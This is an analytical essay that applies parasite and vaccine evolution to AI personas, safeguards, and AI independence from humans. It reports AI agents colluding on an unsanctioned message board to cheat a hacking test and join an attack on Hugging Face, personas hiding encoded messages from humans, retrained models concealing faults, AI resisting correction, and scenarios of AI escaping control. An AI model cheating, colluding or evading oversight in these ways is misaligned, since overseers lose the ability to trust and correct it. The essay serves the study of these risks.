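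Vertical transmission favours mildness because the parasite spreads more when its host does well. Some of the ways AI systems spread also depend on the host doing well, though they don't run from parent to child. A company that prospers with an AI system may hire more people and give them the same system. If the system ruins the company, it can no longer spread this way. But the host here is the company, so the system could exhaust the staff and still spread, provided the company kept growing.

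Personal recommendation is a weaker case. People recommend assistants that have helped them, but they may also recommend ones that flatter them, so how far an assistant spreads this way depends on how satisfied its users are rather than how much they benefit.

Models can also be hosts. If a pattern of text gets into the training data of a model's successor, it has passed from parent to offspring within one model family. Selection should then favour patterns that help the family survive, for instance by making its models popular. This would protect the developer's product, but it would protect users only where their interests match the developer's. The theory's best-supported prediction, that a symbiont should spare the host whose growth spreads it, carries over to AI only in a limited form because that host may not be the user.

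### Douglas's four routes

*Persona Parasitology* distinguishes four ways in which the patterns behind spiral personas could spread, and predicts a different level of harm for each.

| Route | Biological counterpart | Predicted harm to users | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long relationship with one user | Direct contact | Low, perhaps even a benefit | The user has to keep coming back |
| Public posting | Carriage by another animal, such as a mosquito | Higher | The user only has to function long enough to post |
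| Training data | Contaminated surroundings | Highest tolerable | The text remains after the user has stopped |
| AI to AI | Direct contact between AIs | No selection against it | No human takes part |

Douglas adds that a long relationship might favour personas that make users as devoted as possible while leaving them just able to cope with ordinary life. A visibly unwell user is a poor advocate, but a dramatic breakdown attracts attention and might spread the pattern further. Personas can also spread through training data without anyone intending it, since any developer who trains on public text may pick up what earlier personas left there.

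The biological evidence behind this ranking is uneven. The strong experimental evidence concerns transmission from parent to offspring, which is not one of the four routes. Cressler and colleagues knew of no experiment that directly manipulated transmission through the environment to see how harm to the host evolved.

The comparison with mosquitoes also seems to imply less harm to the user, rather than more. The biologist Paul Ewald argued that parasites carried by insects can harm their main host and still spread, because the insect carries them, but should spare the insect. Douglas calls public posting vector transmission because the user carries the pattern to new hosts, which puts the user in the mosquito's role. But formal models do not support Ewald's argument in general, so the analogy is weak evidence either way.

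A long private relationship between a user and an AI may not transmit anything. A pattern that stays with one user for years and never reaches another has a transmission rate of zero in the formula for R0, however good it is for that user. If each new conversation counted as a new host, the pattern could spread, but the user would again be the carrier.

### The forecasts for late 2026

Douglas made four forecasts. The main one, to be checked in late 2026, was that strains would diverge by transmission route. Some would maintain long relationships while others burned out quickly, and some would suit Reddit while others suited Discord, a chat service. Douglas called this probably the easiest forecast to prove wrong. If the phenomenon still looked uniform by late 2026, that would mean selection had not been strong. Parasitology would not be a useful guide if single personas used several routes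 at once.

| Forecast | What would count against it | What people have reported |
|---|---|---|
| Strains diverge by route | Uniform personas, or personas that use several routes | Fewer cases, with no comparison of routes |
| Useful behaviours persist while symbols such as spirals change | The same symbols, with no sign that they help the pattern spread | No systematic follow-up |
| Evasion appears within months of countermeasures | Countermeasures that keep working | A decline around the time OpenAI phased out GPT-4o |
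| Harm splits into very mild and very severe cases | Mostly moderate harm | No measurements over time |

Testing the main forecast would require a survey that sorts personas by transmission route, separately measures harm to their users, and repeats both steps at a later date. Nobody seems to have published one. Searches of public posts cannot replace it, because they miss users who never post. The forecast of a split between mild and severe cases is also hard to test. Severe cases reach the courts and the news, while moderate ones mostly go unrecorded, so moderate cases would seem rare even if they were common.

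The early evidence weighed against the idea of separate strains. In the cases Lopez described from 2025, one user and persona could have a relationship lasting months, post seeds on public forums and write a manifesto meant for future training data, so a single persona could use all three routes. Douglas said such mixing would count against the parasite view, but these cases predate the forecast, and strains might have separated later.

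The third forecast has not been tested fairly. It was about filters that a pattern could evolve to evade, but withdrawing GPT-4o removed the most susceptible host. Lopez had already found personas exchanging encoded messages and discussing how to avoid human detection, so this behaviour is not evidence that patterns adapted to later countermeasures.

It would therefore be wrong to say that observers looked for diverging strains and found none. But Douglas also wrote that if the phenomenon stayed small, strains might take longer to diverge, and parasitology would then do little to help predict what happens next. By that standard the main forecast has failed in practice, though the data are missing, so we can't tell whether its reasoning was sound.

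The AI-to-AI route has better evidence, though not from spiral personas. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a difficult test of hacking skills. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files. The agent that created the board was running out of its computing budget and passed its work to a newer agent with more resources.

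Mistakes spread along with the methods. Chassang (2026) points out in *Interactive Alignment* that the first agent misunderstood how the test was scored and its successors accepted the misunderstanding. He considers this cultural evolution, in which ideas multiply rather than the agents that hold them. Some agents refused to take part, so exposure did not always lead to adoption.

The incident shows that ideas can pass between AI systems in bulk without a person carrying them. It lasted about a week and does not show that selection made the ideas more harmful. Transmission through the board was also more like infection from a contaminated environment than from direct contact, since the successor arrived about ten hours after the board was set up and found the messages already there.

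### Why strains might not diverge

Specialised strains can exist only if their traits stay together. Suppose seeds that work well on Reddit also tend to exhaust their users. If people freely combine parts of different seeds, that association will weaken. When offspring inherit two genes independently, the association between the genes halves every generation, leaving about 3% after five. Texts may mix even more freely, since a user can ask a chatbot to merge any two.

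Douglas expects less mixing than this, because personas with a strong sense of identity may resist it and because a specialist gains little from traits suited to another route. Nobody seems to have tested either reason. Bacteria exchange small rings of DNA called plasmids, sometimes between species, which blurs the boundaries between lineages and helps antibiotic resistance spread quickly. Free mixing could likewise prevent distinct strains from forming while making patterns better at evading defences.

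The other likely obstacle is how quickly companies replace models. A variant that spreads 25% better than its rivals needs about 21 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half. This takes 41 weeks if each generation lasts two weeks, but only nine weeks if each lasts three days. GPT-4o remained in ChatGPT for only about 45 weeks after the personas became common, and was the default model for less than half of that time. *Persona Parasitology* puts the generation time at days to weeks, so rapid replacement may or may not explain the lack of visible strains.

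Generation time certainly matters for transmission through training data. A pattern that can spread only when the next model is trained gets perhaps two generations a year, so 21 generations would take about a decade. Nobody could have expected this route to produce its own strains by the end of 2026.

### Vaccines that protect the host but not the population

Sylvain Gandon and colleagues published the standard model of imperfect vaccines in 2001. It covers "leaky" vaccines, which leave hosts able to catch the parasite and pass it on. Its main result is that a vaccine's effect on virulence depends on what the vaccine does. The last column of this table adds rough equivalents for AI products.

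| What the vaccine does | Predicted effect on virulence | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks infection | None, or a decrease if strains compete within hosts | Stopping seeds from working on a model |
| Slows the parasite's growth | Increase | Limiting daily hours of use |
| Blocks transmission | None, or a decrease if strains compete within hosts | Removing seeds from public forums |
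| Reduces the damage to the host | Usually an increase | Helping users cope so that they can carry on |

The trade-off model shows why reducing damage can backfire. Let ε be how hard a strain exploits its host, measured by the daily death rate it causes in unvaccinated hosts, and suppose a vaccine prevents a fraction r of those deaths without affecting transmission. Among vaccinated hosts,

R0 = √ε / (m + (1 − r)ε)

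which peaks at ε = m/(1 − r). With m at 0.04, the best strain without a vaccine has an ε of 0.04. If everyone receives a vaccine that prevents three quarters of the deaths, the best strain has an ε of 0.16.

| Strain | R0 in vaccinated hosts | Vaccinated hosts killed | Unvaccinated hosts killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ε = 0.04) | 4.0 | 20% | 50% |
| Evolved (ε = 0.16) | 5.0 | 50% | 80% |

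At first the vaccine cuts the death rate among infected hosts from 50% to 20%. As the harsher strain takes over, the rate returns to 50%, and unvaccinated hosts are worse off than before. The original strain would outcompete the harsher one in an unvaccinated population, where its R0 is 2.5 and the harsher strain's is 2.0, so the harsher strain depends on most hosts being vaccinated.

In *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, Bull and Antia (2022) argue that this outcome is less common than the model suggests. A virus whose growth is slowed by a vaccine can evolve to grow faster, which makes it more dangerous to unvaccinated hosts, or it can change so that the immune system no longer recognises it, which need not make it more harmful. Gandon and colleagues deliberately left out the second response, but influenza and the bacteria that cause pneumonia seem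 to have changed mainly in that way. Bull and Antia find no major increase in virulence in response to almost a century of human vaccination, although whooping cough may have become somewhat worse.

Death may not be what usually limits a parasite's spread. Even a mild illness can cut transmission if sick people stay at home, and in that case a vaccine that prevents deaths has little effect on the spread.

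### The experiments on chickens

Marek's disease is the strongest case for the model. *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (Read, Baigent and colleagues, 2015) tested whether vaccination allows the spread of strains that would otherwise kill their hosts too quickly to be passed on.

The researchers divided 200 chicks into ten groups of 20 and vaccinated half of the groups at one day old. Eight days later they infected each group with one of five strains, so that every strain had one vaccinated and one unvaccinated group. The mildest strain killed 60% of unvaccinated birds over two months, while the two most lethal killed all of them within ten days. Birds shed the virus in feather dust, so the researchers measured how much virus the dust contained. Vaccination reduced the total shed by birds with the mildest strain. It increased the total for the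 most lethal strains by several orders of magnitude, because the vaccinated birds lived long enough to shed the virus.

A second experiment measured transmission directly. The researchers housed ten infected birds with ten healthy, unvaccinated ones and used the three most lethal strains.

| Strain | Infected birds unvaccinated | Infected birds vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Two most lethal | No healthy birds caught the virus | All caught it and died |
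| Slightly less lethal | All caught it and died | All caught it, typically nine days sooner, and died |

The slightly less lethal strain took only six days longer to kill all of its unvaccinated hosts, but in that time they shed about 100 times as much virus. A small change in lethality can therefore determine whether a strain spreads. In another experiment, the researchers vaccinated hens instead of chicks, and the antibodies that chicks inherited from their mothers also kept them alive long enough to transmit the most lethal strain.

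The researchers then tested commercial chickens whose mothers had received the usual vaccine. Every healthy bird caught the most lethal strain from vaccinated companions, whether or not it was vaccinated itself. Vaccination kept birds alive and extended their infectious period by about two weeks.

These results show that vaccination can sustain very lethal strains, but Read and colleagues say they do not show that vaccination created them. Poultry farming also changed in other ways, such as the slaughter of meat chickens at about half the age they once were, which by itself should favour faster-killing strains. Vaccines have greatly reduced the industry's losses despite the virus's evolution.

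According to the review *Livestock disease resilience*, a later study, *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence*, found that unvaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill if they caught the virus from vaccinated birds, apparently because they received a smaller dose. A smaller dose could make individual infections milder even while the longer survival of vaccinated birds allows harsher strains to persist.

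For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a safeguard that helps people tolerate a demanding product. Suppose users of a companion app lose so much sleep that they quit after a month, and the company adds reminders that let them keep using it for a year. More demanding versions of the app could then succeed, and people using a copy without the reminders would be harmed most. This would happen only if harm to users had been limiting the app's spread and new versions inherited the harmful features. If harmed users were staying anyway, the reminders would do little to weaken that limit and might simply do good.

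### Antibiotics and filters

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry base their comparison on antibiotics rather than vaccines. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they argue that any attempt to control evolving AI will, "unless 100% efficient", select for the ability to evade that control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds the example of pests that evolve resistance to pesticides.

The condition is too strict. Vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching everyone. A parasite with an R0 of 2.5 declines if a defence blocks more than 60% of its transmission, and it may die out before a resistant variant appears. A defence is risky when it leaves a large population alive under selection pressure for a long time. Chassang notes that antibiotics can select for resistance even at doses too low to stop ordinary bacteria from growing. He argues that AI agents similarly learn from weak safeguards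 how to get past them, and that laboratories with poor security harm everyone else by letting this happen.

Resistance also differs from virulence. A bacterium that survives an antibiotic is harder to treat but may be no more harmful when untreated. The comparison therefore supports the prediction that defences will select for evasion, but predicting greater harm requires the special conditions of the vaccine model.

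Predicting evasion requires almost no biology. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 have a fault that its tests can detect and ten have a fault that the tests cannot detect. Each round of testing removes 90% of the models with the detectable fault.

| Stage | Detectable faults | Undetectable faults | Sound models | Undetectable share of all faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 10 | 890 | 9% |
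| After one round | 10 | 10 | 890 | 50% |
| After two rounds | 1 | 10 | 890 | 91% |

The tests are worth running because they reduce the share of faulty models from 11% to about 1%. But nearly all the remaining faults are ones the developer cannot see, so a clean test result becomes less informative about them. This happens whether the faults came from random mutation or an engineer's mistake, and it requires no hosts, infection or trade-off between harm and spread.

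In this example the number of undetectable faults stays at ten. It can grow if developers build new models from those that pass testing, or adjust those that fail until they pass. Suppose the developer retrains the 100 models with detectable faults, which cures 80 of them but only hides the fault in the other 20. The number of undetectable faults then rises from ten to 30. Developers have sometimes found that penalising visible misbehaviour in training leads a model to conceal it. Whether a hidden fault then spreads depends on what it gains and how often monitors catch it, as in Mohseni's model.

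### Redesigning the filter and the model

Boudry accepts that defences would select for evasion, but he expects an arms race rather than defeat for the defenders. Computer viruses have competed with antivirus software for decades, and some alter their own code, but defenders have adapted each time before the damage became catastrophic. He expects well-behaved AI systems to help track down any that escape.

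The reply is strong because an AI company can not only change its tests but also retrain the model, restore an earlier version or withdraw it. Poultry farmers can change the vaccine against Marek's disease but cannot rewrite the virus. The industry has introduced three generations of vaccine since 1970, and more virulent strains have overcome successive vaccines.

Still, a company will redesign only what it knows is faulty. In the example above, a third round of the same tests would leave all ten undetectable faults in place. A different test that caught half of them would leave five, but one with the same blind spot would catch none. Variety among tests can therefore matter more than repetition. Chassang suggests treating some of the most capable models like the antibiotics that doctors hold in reserve to keep them effective. He would keep these models out of wide use so that the agents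 they may one day have to monitor cannot adapt to them. The same reasoning favours keeping some tests out of training.

Chassang also thinks the comparison with bacteria fails where agents can plan. He prefers to compare such agents with insurgents hiding in a larger population, and recommends training the surrounding agents to recognise misbehaviour, keep evidence of it and report it to people. An agent that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face but told nobody would not have done all that he recommends.

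Redesigning models is least effective against threats that spread as text. A company can retrain every copy of a model it controls, but a file that explains how to get past a safeguard may already be available to other models. Chassang proposes that developers trace the files a misbehaving agent created or read, and block other agents from accessing them. That is practical on a company's own servers, but much less so for a seed that users have already copied to public forums.

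## What happens when AI no longer needs its hosts

Developers can block files and retrain models only on machines they control. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually escape that control and go feral, by accident or because somebody wants it to. He takes comfort from biology, where parasites almost never kill off their host populations and viruses often become less lethal over time. But an AI that could maintain itself would not need its hosts the way those parasites did.

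### How mild the rabbit virus became

Researchers followed the decline of myxoma virus in Australia by collecting wild samples for decades and testing them on laboratory rabbits. Unlike wild rabbits, the laboratory rabbits were not evolving resistance, so they provided a fixed measure of each strain's lethality. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) gives the scale.

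| Grade | Laboratory rabbits killed | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | Up to 13 days |
| 2 | 95–99% | 14–16 days |
| 3 | 70–95% | 17–29 days |
| 4 | 50–70% | 29–50 days |
| 5 | Under 50% | Not determined |

The myxoma strain that Australia released killed an estimated 99.8% of infected rabbits. According to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* (Kerr, Ghedin and colleagues, 2012), slightly milder strains took over within two years but still killed 90% to 99%. For the next 30 years most strains killed 70% to 95%, so the virus became less lethal without becoming mild.

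The myxoma virus spreads by sticking to mosquitoes' mouthparts when they probe an infected rabbit's skin. It does not multiply inside the mosquitoes, so it needs a rabbit that stays alive with a lot of virus in its skin. Grade 1 strains killed rabbits too early, and the immune system cleared grade 5 strains too quickly. Mosquitoes spread grade 4 best in laboratory rabbits, but grade 3 dominated in the wild, probably because wild rabbits' growing resistance made every strain milder in them.

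In an experiment with fleas, the rabbits that infected the most fleas were those that stayed ill for several weeks and then died. Rabbits that recovered were poor sources of infection, whichever strain of the virus they had, so selection favoured strains that killed rabbits slowly over strains that rabbits survived.

Much of the fall in deaths came from changes in the rabbits. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers took rabbits from successive generations that had never been exposed to the virus and infected them all with the same grade 3 strain. In seven years, the share that died fell from 90% to 26%. The population had become resistant because the disease killed the rabbits that lacked resistance. Seven human generations would take nearly two centuries. People can also protect themselves by learning, which is much faster, but the rabbit study provides no evidence about that.

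Then lethal strains became more common again in some places. In Britain, grade 2 strains made up nearly 36% of samples by 1981, and grade 4 strains less than 2%. Most of 20 samples from Spain in the early 1990s were roughly grade 1 or 2, although the researchers there used a different test. Researchers graded six Australian samples from the 1990s, and three were grade 1. Six samples are too few to show how common such strains were, but they show that the strains had not disappeared. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, a later study, tested viruses collected between 2012 and 2015 and found that all of them could kill rabbits quickly.

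The rabbits' resistance probably drove this rise, according to *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain*, because a strain that resistant rabbits can clear quickly spreads poorly. The virus also seems able to become lethal through many different genetic changes, since the three grade 1 strains from the 1990s shared no mutation that the milder strains lacked. The descendants of a mild strain may therefore not be mild, which matters for the hope that feral AI would stay as docile as its breeders made it.

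How mild a parasite is depends on its host. Myxoma virus causes only a harmless lump in the skin of its original host, a South American forest rabbit, as the old law of declining virulence would predict. The review by Kerr and colleagues also describes a related Californian virus that causes only a lump in its own host but often kills European rabbits before the usual symptoms appear. Similarly, an AI system that years of use had made harmless to adults could still harm children.

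### Why parasites seldom finish off their hosts

According to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, the virus cut rabbit numbers by more than 90% in Australia and by an estimated 99% in Britain. In the early 1990s, rabbit numbers in Australia's farming regions were still perhaps 5% of their former level. Rabbits survived in both countries, so the case fits Boudry's rule, but few people would find the same outcome reassuring for humans.

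The rule holds for parasites with only one host species. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, a 2006 article about a contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils, reports no known case in which such a parasite drove its host species to extinction. *Populations of a Susceptible Amphibian Species Can Grow* gives two reasons: parasites and hosts usually share a long evolutionary history, and transmission normally falls as hosts become scarce. The first reason doesn't apply when a parasite is new to its host, as AI is to people, so only the second could apply to AI.

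Scarcity stops protecting a species when the parasite can live in another one. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* explains that tadpoles and more tolerant species carry the fungus that has devastated many amphibians, and keep producing its infective stages while vulnerable animals die out. Suppose a frog species loses 10% of its members each year to a fungus that nearby toads carry unharmed, and births only offset deaths from other causes. The frogs will fall to half their number in about seven years and to 1% in about 44, but the fungus won't run short of hosts because it can live in the toads. *Community Epidemiology Framework for Classifying Disease Threats* treats parasites with such a reservoir as a particular concern for this reason.

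Being rare also does little to protect hosts that seek one another out. The Tasmanian devils' cancer spreads through bites, which are most common around mating, and animals look for mates even when few are left. An AI system that reaches people over the internet would not depend on them living close together either.

For AI, the reservoir could be data centres and power stations run by machines, or it could be other people. A company's system might ruin one group and still be kept in operation by profits from another, even as the harmed group shrank.

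Boudry mentions one exception in a footnote, which is that humans drove several species of large animal to extinction near the end of the last ice age. He attributes this to the gap in intelligence between hunters and prey, but it may also be partly because the hunters had other food. His other reason for confidence is that well-behaved AI would keep feral AI in check. That depends on how strong the well-behaved AI is, not on how parasites behave.

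### What an uncaring AI would pay for

Mohseni asks when a relationship can leave both humans and a self-interested AI better off than they would be apart. In the model, humans get a share x of one unit of resources and the AI keeps 1 − x. The AI needs human labour, institutions and infrastructure to be fully productive, and humans can supply these only if they get at least a share x̄. With this help, the AI's output is κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability. Without it, output per unit of resources falls to a fraction θ of that level. θ measures the AI's independence and ranges from 0, if it can produce nothing alone, to 1, if it is just as productive without people.

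If the AI took everything and worked alone, it would produce κθ. Cooperation is better for it only if κ(1 − x) is greater than κθ, which means that x must be below 1 − θ. Humans gain only if their share is above x_h, the amount that would make them as well off as they were before AI. A share that suits both therefore exists only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

Making the AI a thousand times more productive raises what it gets from cooperating and what it gets alone by the same factor, so the choice between them depends only on its independence.

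Mohseni calculates x_h by setting the human payoff at 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of resources when humans use them. Before AI, humans had all the resources (x = 1) and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. They reach that level again when sx is 1, which gives x_h = 1/s. If AI makes resources five times as productive for humans, x_h is 0.2, so humans need a fifth of the resources to match their earlier payoff. With x̄ at 0.1, the limit on independence is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

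| Independence θ | Most the AI would give | Least humans need | Shares that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Between 0.20 and 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Between 0.20 and 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.20 | None |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | None |

At 0.85, the AI would still pay for human help, but not enough to make up for what humans have lost. Humans can therefore be useful to an AI and still be worse off because of it.

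Humans may do badly even below the limit. Bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if it broke down, and a conflict could leave them with less than they had before AI. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them just enough to keep working, which is a share of 0.1 in this example. Their payoff would be 0.39, or 38% below the old level, and they would accept it if a breakdown would leave them with even less. When Mohseni tried thousands of combinations of assumptions, the condition on θ held in 62% of them, but humans ended up better off without the AI caring about them in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

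Humans could also gain leverage from the ability to do damage. To keep their old position against a fully independent AI, they would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of its potential output. A fixed ability to do damage would give them less leverage as that output grows. The arrangement would also stop being a mutualism, since the AI would be better off without people.

None of this requires natural selection. The calculation compares what two parties can do at a single moment, so it would apply even to one AI that a company had designed and never copied. It therefore holds even though AI systems lack a unit of inheritance, vary by design and have few lineages. Breeding matters only because it might produce an AI that cares about people, which would make the assumption of an uncaring AI false. Mohseni's other result, on misaligned variants, implies that such care lasts under competition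 only if sanctions outweigh the disadvantage it brings.

Mohseni's argument also supplies a reason for harm that virulence theory lacks. In the formula for R0, a parasite that no longer needs its host has no reason to spare it or to harm it. Mohseni argues that humans and the AI want the same resources, and that whatever humans keep is lost to an AI that does not care about them. Mohseni agrees that an AI that wanted nothing humans have could leave them alone, no worse off than before.

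### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution relies on natural selection. A lineage of AI systems shares weights and infrastructure, so one fault or power failure can hit every copy at once. Each copy either uses a fraction of its resources to help humans or uses everything for its own replication. Helping slows growth in normal times, but after a shared failure, humans restore some of the copies and prefer those that helped.

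Growth compounds, so a single disaster can cancel the gains of many good generations. Suppose failures occur in 2% of AI generations, helping uses 10% of a copy's resources, humans restore only helpful copies, and no copy can restore itself. Suppose also that an unhelpful copy leaves 1.2 successors in a normal generation and a restored copy leaves one. Long-run growth then depends on the share of copies that help, as follows.

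| Copies that help | Successors per copy, normal generation | Successors per copy, after a failure | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 0 | Extinct at the first failure |
| 5% | 1.19 | 0.05 | 12.1% |
| 20% | 1.18 | 0.20 | 13.5% |
| All | 1.08 | 1.00 | 7.8% |

The best share to devote to helping people is the chance of a failure divided by the loss from helping, here 0.02/0.10 = 20%. This limited amount of help works like insurance for the lineage. Nobody has to intend this, because lineages that help too little or too much fall behind.

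The result assumes that copies choose independently. If all copies of a lineage did the same thing at the same time, mixing choices would bring no benefit, and selection would favour always making the same one. Copies of one model often respond alike to similar requests, so the assumption is less likely to hold for AI than for animals.

Two thresholds limit the insurance. One concerns how accurately people aim their help. Let a be the chance that they restore a helpful copy, and 1 − a the chance that they restore an unhelpful one. With no ability to self-restore, selection favours some helpfulness only if

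a > ((1 − p)c + p) / ((1 − p)c + 2p)

where p is the chance of a failure. With the numbers above, a must exceed about 0.86. At 0.9, the favoured share of helpful copies is about 8% instead of 20%. Below 0.86, unhelpful copies get so much of the restoration for nothing that paying for it is a waste.

It is hard to say how accurate people's judgments would be. If people restore AI systems out of attachment, as partly happened when customers won back GPT-4o, AI lineages will gain more by being lovable than by being useful.

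The other threshold is for self-restoration. Even if people aim with perfect accuracy, helpfulness disappears once a lineage can restore itself to a fraction p/((1 − p)c) of what humans could do for it. This limit is about 20% here and drops to about 13% at 95% accuracy. An AI could therefore recover much better with human help than without it and still have no evolutionary reason to earn that help. Mohseni's limit of 80% does not conflict with the 20% limit, because it measures independence in production rather than in recovery, but the two figures show how much any such number depends on the model behind it.

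A lineage might cross this threshold by putting resources into its own repair. Selection favours whichever gives more recovery for the same resources, helping humans or self-repair, so helpfulness would drop suddenly to zero once self-repair gave more. A lineage might also cross the threshold simply by growing. If human repair crews can restore only a limited number of copies, each copy's share of that repair shrinks as the population expands. Starting from a self-restoration ratio of 3%, a sevenfold increase in population would be enough. This would not happen with repairs that serve every copy at once, such as a software patch.

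Rewarding helpful systems with extra resources in normal times could work better than rescuing them after disasters. Lo and Zhao show that if these rewards cover the cost of helping, selection favours full helpfulness, even in systems that can restore themselves. With 95% accuracy and a 10% cost, a reward worth about 11% of a system's normal output is enough. That sounds affordable for paying customers today, but 11% of a much larger output might not be.

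### Who does the checking?

Directing help to the right AI systems takes effort, because somebody has to find out which ones benefit people. Those who never check enjoy the results too. Lo and Zhao model this with two types of human. One makes the effort to direct its help, while the other restores AI systems at random. If both benefit equally from helpful AI, the type that makes the effort leaves fewer descendants and dies out. Helpfulness among AI systems then disappears too, even if they still depend entirely on people.

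If people who check keep part of the benefit, the outcome depends on how many of them there are. In the example above, at least 71% of people would have to aim perfectly before selection favoured any helpfulness, assuming the rest chose at random. Below that level, checking dies out because it brings the checker no benefit, but well above it the benefit can outweigh the effort and checking can spread.

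The model assumes that people inherit the habit of checking, which is doubtful, and any effect of inheritance would take many generations to matter. The free-rider problem arises even without this assumption. A customer who buys a popular chatbot without researching it already relies on others to have checked it. The model also leaves out the ways societies deal with such problems, such as paying inspectors out of taxes.

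The results about AI depend more heavily on inheritance. Selection can favour a tendency to help, or investment in self-repair, only if a lineage passes it on. Planning could partly replace inheritance, since a company that wanted the fastest long-run growth might choose the same 20% deliberately. But companies that expect to replace a model within a year have little reason to protect it against a failure that happens once in 50 generations.

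Selection in the model is also very slow. In three examples where people first controlled AI replication and then stopped, populations typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to approach the share that selection favoured. At two releases a year, that is 300 to 1,100 years. Developers will redesign their systems many times before then, so the model is a poor guide to this century unless AI systems start to reproduce much faster.

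Lo and Zhao also test whether AI could wipe people out. In their model, the human population cannot shrink to nothing if AI cannot restore itself at all. With fewer people to make repairs, each failure reduces the AI population further, and AI does less harm. Scarcity protects rabbits from myxoma in the same way. If AI can restore itself well enough, people lose this protection, much as the frogs did because of the toads. The AI population can then keep growing while the human population declines, and growth or decline in either population leads to more of the same.

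In one set of 1,000 simulations with self-restoring AI, humans reached a safe, growing state within ten human generations in 52% of runs. All runs started from the same conditions and differed only in when failures occurred. More failures early on slowed the AI and gave the human population time to grow. But these simulations assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours, which is hard to reconcile with the other examples, where adjustment takes centuries.

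### Institutions that needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account outside biology of what happens when a system stops needing its hosts. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because these systems could not run without them. People influence them openly through voting and consumer choice. They also have a less visible influence, because a government that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and they can refuse orders.

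Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which already depend less on taxing their citizens and where citizens tend to have less influence. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, ordinary states would come to resemble them. AI could also take over policing and surveillance, leaving protesters with less leverage. In this account, all of this could happen even if AI did not seek power and behaved as its owners intended.

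The comparison supports only a tendency. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions built while a state depended on its people can therefore survive after that dependence weakens. However, Norway still relies on its citizens to staff its government, courts and army, so its example does not show what would happen if none of those jobs required people.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about ideologies. An ideology that destroyed all its followers could not survive, which has limited how harmful ideologies become. If AI systems could sustain an ideology without human followers, that limit would disappear. The old argument that parasites must spare their hosts likewise holds only while parasites need hosts to survive.

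### Limited wants and cheap needs

Perhaps an independent AI would not want very much. Mohseni describes an AI's care as a weight, α, on the human payoff, with 1 − α on its own goal. If the AI is fully independent and humans need a fifth of all resources, α must be at least

0.2κ / (0.2κ + 0.63)

This is 0.24 when κ is 1, 0.76 when it is 10 and 0.997 when it is 1,000. The more an AI could do with the resources humans need, the more it has to care about humans to leave them alone. But this holds only for goals that no amount of resources can satisfy. If the AI has a limited goal, extra resources eventually become worth little to it, and moderate care is enough for it to leave humans alone. Mohseni accepts this, and says that unlimited goals are an assumption rather than a result.

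Supporting people might also come to take a much smaller share of resources. If resources in human hands became 100 times as productive, people would need only 1% of them to be as well off as before. An AI that cared about people even slightly might leave them that much. Mohseni replies that an AI with no care at all would have no reason to give up even 1%, however much the economy grew, and that technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point. Mohseni is right about a completely indifferent AI, but the outcome then depends on whether developers can instil a small amount of care, which is much easier than achieving near-perfect alignment.

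A related objection is that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this if people want only consumption. But people may also value being able to correct the AI, and even an AI with a limited goal has some reason to resist correction that would stop it from reaching that goal.

### New work and obedient tools

Earlier machines created jobs as well as destroying them, and AI may do the same. If new tasks for people kept appearing, θ might never reach 1. Mohseni allows for this, and the result then describes what would follow. But the tasks would have to be valuable enough. In the example with a limit of 0.8, human work would have to account for more than a fifth of the AI's full output.

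Workers would also have to avoid undercutting one another. If an AI can get the same help from several groups, it need not give any of them more than they would have without a deal. Only people who control something it cannot get elsewhere, such as the supply of chips, keep their leverage. In one of Mohseni's examples, the 5% of people who control computing stay better off than before AI until the AI is 92% independent, even if it does not care about them. The other 95% need a care weight of 0.81 to stay better off when it is only half independent. Most of that gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions that the majority have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict.

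AI might also remain a tool. Boudry argues that present systems have no drives of their own and would sit idle forever if nobody asked them for anything. If that remains true, humanity would not be bargaining with an AI. The other party in Mohseni's model would be the people who control the AI, and α would be how much they care about everyone else. An AI that remains a tool would not pursue its own ends, but workers whom those people no longer need would still be at risk. Laws could protect these workers as long as whoever enforces the laws has a reason to keep doing so.

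### Mitochondria and horses

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in complex cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago. Most of their genes have since moved to the host cell's nucleus, so the host largely controls them. Farm animals number in the billions, though they depend on people, who are far more capable than they are.

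Mohseni answers that such partners survive because the stronger side still needs them or controls their reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to do an essential job its mitochondria had done, and then lost them. Tractors and motor vehicles replaced horses and mules in the United States, and most of those animals disappeared.

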